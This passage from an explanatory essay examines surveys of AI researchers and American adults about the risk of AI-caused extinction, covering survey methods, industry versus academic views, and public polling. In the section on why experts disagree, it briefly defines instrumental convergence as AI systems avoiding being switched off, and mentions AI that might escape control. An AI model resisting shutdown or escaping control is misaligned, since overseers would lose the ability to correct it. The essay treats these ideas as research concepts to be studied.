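Even a perfectly worded survey question would collect only guesses. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who points to 2012 research in which experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than other people's. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything moved from 2059 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. A 12-year shift in little more than a year suggests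 that these forecasts were not very reliable.

Grace told New Scientist that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact figure. She is right, because the surveys are strong evidence against the claim that almost nobody in the field takes the danger seriously, but weak evidence about how large the danger is.

### Extinction among other worries

A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else. In the December 2024 survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77 per cent thought the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 per cent thought so about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the scenario closest to the extinction statements.

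Portfolio also describes another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Grace criticises that survey because only 4 per cent of the people invited took part and its authors did not fully explain how they chose whom to invite. She has an interest in defending her own survey, but these are real weaknesses. The results don't contradict each other in any case, since one survey measures how likely people think a disaster is and the other measures what is most on their minds.

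Researchers were split on how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent since 2023. A petition for a pause could have collected thousands of genuine signatures from this field without showing that as many researchers preferred a faster pace as a slower one.

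*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries thought 18 out of 24 kinds of risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These estimates can't be compared with estimates of extinction, because the threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and one very bad cyberattack could cause losses that large. The panel also used the Delphi method, in which experts read one another's reasons between rounds and revise their answers. This can correct mistakes, but it also makes the answers less independent. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an earlier forecasting tournament produced an estimate of about 3 per cent for extinction from AI this century.

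### Company and university researchers

Company researchers should give higher estimates of the danger than university researchers if a financial stake leads people to exaggerate it, and lower estimates if employers discourage alarm. Comparing the two groups is the most direct test of whether employment predicts belief, although recruitment could also produce a gap. None of these surveys provides an adequate comparison.

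AI Impacts says only that the 2023 medians in industry and in academia were both at least 5 per cent. This rules out the simplest version of the marketing charge, in which people who sell AI pretend to fear it and disinterested scientists don't worry at all. But the two medians could still differ widely, with one at 5 per cent and the other at 20. "Industry" also includes many companies that don't train frontier models. The sample probably includes few staff from frontier developers, because AI Impacts finds people through their publications and those companies now publish less.

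The Delphi panel had even fewer people from frontier developers, only nine, compared with 102 from universities. Suppose half of university researchers and 60 per cent of company researchers would put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. A survey would need almost 400 people in each group to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. This gap is consistent with company leaders exaggerating, but they have also seen unreleased models that most of the panel have not. The comparison also concerns the speed of progress rather than the danger, and a few chief executives can't represent thousands of employees.

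The panel also shows how easily a survey result can be misreported. Wladawsky-Berger repeats the finding that the average expert saw only a 23 per cent chance of the "rapid" scenario by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute later corrected this after critics pointed out that it had never asked for a probability. It had asked the experts what share of the panel would eventually choose that scenario as the best match for reality.

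There is better evidence that where AI experts work is linked to how much they trust companies. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, AI experts at universities were considerably more likely than those at private companies to have little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. This doesn't show that the two groups disagree about extinction. The difference may also arise because people who trust companies are more willing to work for them.

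### Why experts disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research, and how they reacted to its main arguments and the usual objections. The experts fell into two broad groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that might escape control.

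Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about such ideas. Even so, 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. This may help, but people may also read about AI safety because they are already afraid. The AI Impacts data suggest that the effect is small. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or only somewhat higher than those of researchers who had thought about them less.

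In 2023, respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment, and women generally expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Neither difference has an obvious connection to respondents' employers.

### What the public makes of the warnings

In June 2023, days after the extinction statement appeared, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked roughly 2,400 American adults whether they agreed with it. Nearly six in ten agreed and about a quarter disagreed.

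The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation and just after Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is accurate only if it includes the people who chose "moderate". Without them, the share is 37 per cent.

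Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. A single poll can't show whether Coxon and Amodei changed people's views from the week before. Americans were already pessimistic about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts.

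More than half of the adults in the same Pew survey had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. By contrast, about three-quarters of Americans in a separate 2024 Pew survey had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public interest. The questions differ, and the second was about scientists in general, so this doesn't prove that people would believe Geoffrey Hinton over Sam Altman. Some people might even find Altman's warning more convincing, because he seems to be speaking against his own interest.

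A pollster could settle this with an experiment that shows everyone the same warning but tells one randomly chosen half that it came from a chief executive and the other half that it came from a professor. Any large difference in belief would be due to the messenger. The Politico poll can't isolate the messenger's effect, because its respondents had heard the warning from company leaders, their employees and their critics over the previous week.
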